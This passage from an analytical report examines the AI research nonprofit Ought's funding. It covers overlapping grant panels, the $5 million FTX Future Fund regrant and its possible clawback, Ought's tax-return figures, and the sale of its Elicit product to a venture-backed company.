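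The panels also overlapped, so their decisions to fund Ought were not fully independent. Habryka and Alex Zhu both wrote up grants for the Long-Term Future Fund in spring 2019 and served as S-Process recommenders later that year. Habryka was a recommender again in 2021. Critch, another 2019 recommender, had cofounded the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, set up the Survival and Flourishing Fund with Tallinn's support and helped develop the S-Process. None of this shows that any of them pushed for Ought. The Long-Term Future Fund usually had the most enthusiastic manager write up a grant, and Wage wrote up Ought's.

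Such overlap is hard to avoid in a small field, where few people can assess research like Ought's and many of them advise several funders. But it makes a funding base more fragile, because if a few people change their minds, several grants could be affected at once.

The published awards may also be misleading because they leave out a lot of money. From March 2018 to February 2022, Ought reported $8.10 million in contributions, but the published awards for those years add up to only $4.91 million. Christiano's 2018 grant and Ben Delo's own donation are probably part of the $3.19 million difference. In the year to February 2021, Ought reported $1.78 million in contributions, though no funder published a new award to it. In the year to February 2024, it reported $1.36 million in contributions, and the only published award was for $358,000.

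Differences in when Ought recorded its gifts could explain some of the gap in a single year, but probably not most of a gap that adds up over four years. US charities generally don't have to disclose their donors' names publicly in these filings. If the missing money came from new donors, Ought's funding was more diversified than the table suggests, but if Christiano or another regular donor gave most of it, Ought may have been even more dependent on a few people.

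## The FTX grant and the move to investor funding

In the first half of 2022, the FTX Future Fund awarded Ought $5 million. That was 1.6 times the total Open Philanthropy had recommended for Ought, and more than six times the total Ought received from all donors in the year to February 2022. FTX filed for bankruptcy a little over four months after the fund announced the award. Ten months later, Ought announced that it had sold Elicit to a company with investors.

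### A very large regrant

The award was a regrant, which means that someone outside the Future Fund proposed it. The fund's staff described the process in *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, leopold and colleagues, 2022). They gave more than 100 outside people, called regrantors, budgets of between $100,000 and a few million dollars, and paid them according to the volume and quality of their grants. The staff screened each proposal mainly for possible harms, conflicts of interest and effects on the effective altruism community. They approved proposals by default, usually within 72 hours.

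The fund's one stated reason for paying Ought to build its product, Elicit, was that the work contributed to research on reducing alignment risk by extending human supervision through "process-based systems". This is the idea of process supervision.

By mid-June 2022, regrantors had made 168 grants and investments worth about $31 million, and Ought's award was about 16% of that total. The average award was around $185,000, and 110 of the 168 were below $50,000. Regrants for AI work came to $11 million, so Ought probably received nearly half of that.

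It is unclear who proposed the grant. At $5 million, it looks too big for a regrantor's budget of "a few million", though the fund topped up the budgets of some very active regrantors. A few dozen other people could recommend grants without having a budget, and one of them may have proposed this one.

Regranting was meant to find projects that the fund's staff would otherwise have missed, and Ought hardly fits that description, since well-known donors had funded it for four years. Speed was also more useful for small grants. The fund once approved a grant to a law student within 24 hours, in time for him to turn down a job at a law firm. Ought had more than two years of spending in reserve in February 2022, so it could have waited longer for a closer review.

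The fund's staff may have known Ought well enough to decide quickly. They estimated that about 80% of the regranted money went to grants they would probably have been happy to make without deferring much to the regrantor. But the other 20%, about $6.2 million, could include the whole Ought award, so the estimate doesn't show whether they would have chosen Ought themselves. They planned a more systematic review of the regrants in October 2022. FTX collapsed the next month, and the fund does not appear to have published a review of the Ought grant.

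### What happened to the $5 million

Ought very likely received the full amount. Civic Intelligence, a site that republishes charities' tax returns, lists contributions of $5,002,325 for Ought's accounting year from March 2022 to February 2023, which is $2,325 more than the award. The public version of the return leaves out donors' names, but no other published award falls in that year.

The figure doesn't seem to include unpaid promises, because the balance sheet on Intellispect, another site that draws on tax returns, shows no pledges or grants still owed to Ought at the end of the year. Ought's cash and savings also grew by about $2 million that year, while it spent $3.1 million, so roughly $5.1 million must have come in. It would be a strange coincidence if donors who never published their gifts had given almost exactly $5 million, though it is possible.

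It is unknown whether Ought kept the money. Under US bankruptcy law, an estate can try to recover gifts that an insolvent company made in the two years before it filed, because the company got nothing of similar value in return. FTX filed on November 11, 2022. Its advisers at first expected to repay customers only in part (Fortune, 2025), so the estate had good reason to pursue donations. However, FTX's charitable money came from several legal entities, not all of which were in the bankruptcy, and the fund's update doesn't identify the one that paid Ought.

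Other charities returned FTX money. GiveWell, which recommends charities, had directed a $1.5 million FTX grant to its top charities in May 2022. It returned $625,000 two years later, after the estate proposed that GiveWell and the intermediary that passed on the money each repay half, less costs. The Effective Ventures charities repaid all of the roughly $26.8 million they had received. The estate collected about $70 million in total from more than 50 nonprofits without going to court. These cases show that Ought faced a real risk of having to return money, but they are not evidence that it settled.

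The estate had until November 2024 to file such claims, and it apparently did not try to extend the deadline. If it had not sued Ought by then, and Ought had not agreed to more time, Ought was probably safe from a suit after that.

Ought's tax returns offer only indirect evidence about repayment of the FTX grant. At the end of February 2023, its liabilities were $217,117, all unpaid bills and accrued expenses. Owain Evans signed that return in January 2024, more than a year after FTX's bankruptcy. A charity normally records a repayment as a liability if it thinks it will probably have to pay and can estimate the amount. Ought may therefore have thought repayment unlikely, or been unable to estimate the amount.

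According to ProPublica, Ought's net assets fell by $3.75 million the following year, although it spent only $250,295 more than it took in. The published summary of its return doesn't explain the other $3.5 million of the drop. Ought might have paid that money to the FTX estate or transferred it to Elicit as part of the sale, but there is no public evidence for either, and neither Ought nor the estate appears to have said what happened to the grant.

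Even an unresolved claim on the FTX money would have mattered a lot to Ought. Its $5.7 million in net assets at the end of February 2023 would have lasted about 22 months at the previous year's rate of spending. Without the FTX money, it would have had about $707,000, enough for less than three months.

### How Elicit changed what Ought needed

FTX did not cause the shift to Elicit, which followed the end of the factored evaluation experiments in 2019. What the FTX grant did was make it possible to grow much faster:

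| Year to end of February | Contributions | Total revenue | Spending | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $4,745,714 | $4,745,714 | $1,183,867 | $3,835,849 |
| 2021 | $1,775,188 | $1,778,546 | $1,174,218 | $4,425,979 |
| 2022 | $766,287 | $796,178 | $1,559,266 | $3,767,971 |
| 2023 | $5,002,325 | $5,063,386 | $3,124,620 | $5,706,738 |
| 2024 | $1,360,613 | $2,159,515 | $2,409,810 | $1,956,145 |
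| 2025 | not listed | $8,185,576 | $43,510 | $10,098,211 |

In the year before the FTX grant, Ought spent about twice what it took in. The next year, it doubled its spending. Pay and benefits rose from $1.01 million to $1.74 million, and information technology cost $1.13 million, more than double Ought's total non-staff spending the year before. The return doesn't break down the technology spending, but Elicit probably accounted for much of it, since running language models for thousands of users is expensive.

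A research lab can control such costs by running fewer experiments, but they are harder to budget for with a free product because each new user adds to them without bringing in revenue. Elicit had about 10,000 monthly users in August 2022 and more than 200,000 by September 2023.

Someone asked about this in Ought's August 2022 question session. The staff said that, besides the experiment with user donations, they might later launch more commercial products, such as an interface for research organizations to run Elicit on their own documents. They agreed that willingness to pay was one of the best signs that a product was valuable, but wanted to balance this against keeping a good tool accessible.

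Donations from users can't have raised much that year. If $5 million of the contributions came from FTX, all other donors gave $2,325. With the $4,000 that Ought earned from services and $9,130 in miscellaneous revenue, the total is still only about $15,500, or half a percent of what Ought spent.

Sales did better, with Ought reporting $795,267 in revenue from services in the year to February 2024, about a third of its spending. ProPublica's summary does not show who the customers were. Some of the money may have come from people paying for Elicit, and some from the new company paying Ought for work during the handover.

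### The sale

The sale covered Elicit's intellectual property. When Ought announced it, it said that an independent board had made the decision, with advice from nonprofit lawyers and an independent valuation. The board consisted of Owain Evans, Paul Christiano and Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher active in effective altruism. Ought said that none of them had a conflict of interest in the new company. It did not publish the valuation or say how large its stake in the company was.

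Ought's board had changed shortly before the sale. Cotton-Barratt joined in May 2023. Andreas Stuhlmüller, who went on to run Elicit, was Ought's chief executive and a director until August, when Evans took over as chief executive. Ought may have made these changes so that people without a stake in Elicit would decide on the sale.

But Stuhlmüller had another role that the announcement didn't mention. Ought's return for the year to February 2023 describes him as its "sole member", a position somewhat like that of a sole shareholder, but with no right to profits. Only the sole member could elect directors, and he had the exclusive right to vote on any sale of substantially all of Ought's assets. If these rules still applied in September, Stuhlmüller, the buyer's founder, had chosen, or could have chosen, the people who set Ought's terms, and he had a vote on the sale himself. Ought may have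 changed the rules before then, or he may have agreed not to use his powers.

Ought's conflict-of-interest policy required anyone with an interest in a transaction to disclose it and leave the room while the board decided whether the terms were fair. The board also had to collect data on whether the price was reasonable, and could look into alternatives. Christiano had given Ought at least $900,000 of his own money, so he had reason to want a fair price. Still, Ought would have made a stronger case for the board's independence by explaining what happened to Stuhlmüller's voting rights.

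Elicit announced a $9 million seed round, usually a startup's first substantial investment. The venture capital firm Fifty Years led the round, and four other funds took part. Individual investors included Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and cofounders of GitHub and Dropbox. Elicit planned to spend the money on developing the product and hiring.

### Why Ought chose a company

One explanation is that grants could not support a growing product. The seed round was larger than Ought's contributions in any single year, including the FTX year. The Future Fund no longer existed, Open Philanthropy had published no new grant since January 2020, and the one published award in 2023, of $358,000, would have covered about six weeks of spending at the previous year's rate. The first reason the board gave for the sale was that it would let Elicit raise funding and expand.

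A charity can charge for a service, as Ought did, but it can't sell shares in itself. So if Elicit needed millions of dollars before it could earn them, and donors would not provide the money, starting a company was the obvious way to raise it. But Ought still had enough money for nearly two years, as long as nobody reclaimed the FTX grant, which weakens this explanation.

The other explanation is that Ought's mission called for a company anyway. In the question session, three months before FTX collapsed, the staff said they wanted Elicit to prove that a safer way of building AI systems could also compete. They hoped other developers would copy the approach out of self-interest, "not because it's safe". A product funded by donations is not very good evidence that the approach can compete, because it can survive even if customers prefer something else. The staff also thought working on a product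 gave them faster feedback, and that they needed users who cared about good reasoning and had hard problems to apply it to.

However, in August 2022 the staff were discussing commercial products as additions to Elicit that might help pay for it, and Ought would presumably have kept control of them. That is quite different from selling Elicit to a company partly owned by venture capitalists. Ought's mission explains why it was comfortable with a commercial product, but not why the sale happened in 2023.

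The board's statement combines the two explanations. The board said it might be important to keep AI's ability to help people find good answers "as advanced as technologically feasible at any moment in time". That goal is very expensive, because it means keeping up with companies that have far more money than any charity in this field. On that view of the mission, Ought would have needed investors even if FTX had survived. The public evidence is weak, but the most plausible account is that Ought was already moving toward a commercial product, and that losing its largest funder made it move sooner and further.

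### What Ought's stake is worth

Ought's returns give only rough limits on the value of its stake. At the end of February 2024, five months after the announcement, Ought's total assets were $1.96 million, so it can't have valued the stake at more than that. The return for that year shows no revenue from asset sales. A year later, Ought's assets had risen to $10.1 million, on revenue of $8.19 million and spending of $43,510.

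Civic Intelligence's figures do not show where the $8.19 million came from. Ought's stake in Elicit is a more likely source than a large donation, because it would be odd for a donor to give so much to a charity that had nearly stopped operating. Ought may have sold some of its shares or raised their value in its accounts.

Elicit has since raised another $22 million in a Series A, the round that normally follows a seed round. Spark Capital and Footwork led it, and Fifty Years and two other earlier investors invested again. Elicit had over 400,000 monthly users at the time, and the round valued it at $100 million. At that valuation, $8.19 million would buy about 8% of the company. This only illustrates the scale, because Ought may have used a different price, and investors often get shares with better terms than earlier owners have.

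### Charitable money in a commercial product

Donors gave Ought $13.1 million in the five years to February 2023. Some of this paid for experiments that had little to do with Elicit, but much of the rest paid for Elicit itself, which private investors now partly own. The FTX Future Fund's regranting program gave Ought $5 million as a grant, so it received no shares in Elicit, though the program also made investments, including $1 million in the prediction market company Manifold Markets. Elicit's seed investors received shares for their $9 million. The worry is that donors to a charity ended up subsidizing investors, and that the new company's owners could later put profit ahead of the donors' purpose.

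Ought answered that the sale served its mission and was financially prudent because of the value of the shares it received. If Elicit returns profits to its investors, Ought may start working again. Elicit is a public benefit corporation with the same stated mission as Ought.

If the price was fair, this answers the first part of the worry well, because the donors' money became shares of equal value, which the charity still owns. An independent valuation is the right way to check the price, but outsiders can't judge the result without seeing the valuation or the size of the stake.

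Elicit's directors must weigh its mission, but they can still decide in favor of profit, and Ought's donors have no vote in the company. Ought has some influence as a shareholder, but it has not said how much. If Ought's $10.1 million in assets is mostly Elicit shares, it can't spend most of that money on research until it sells the shares or Elicit pays out profits.
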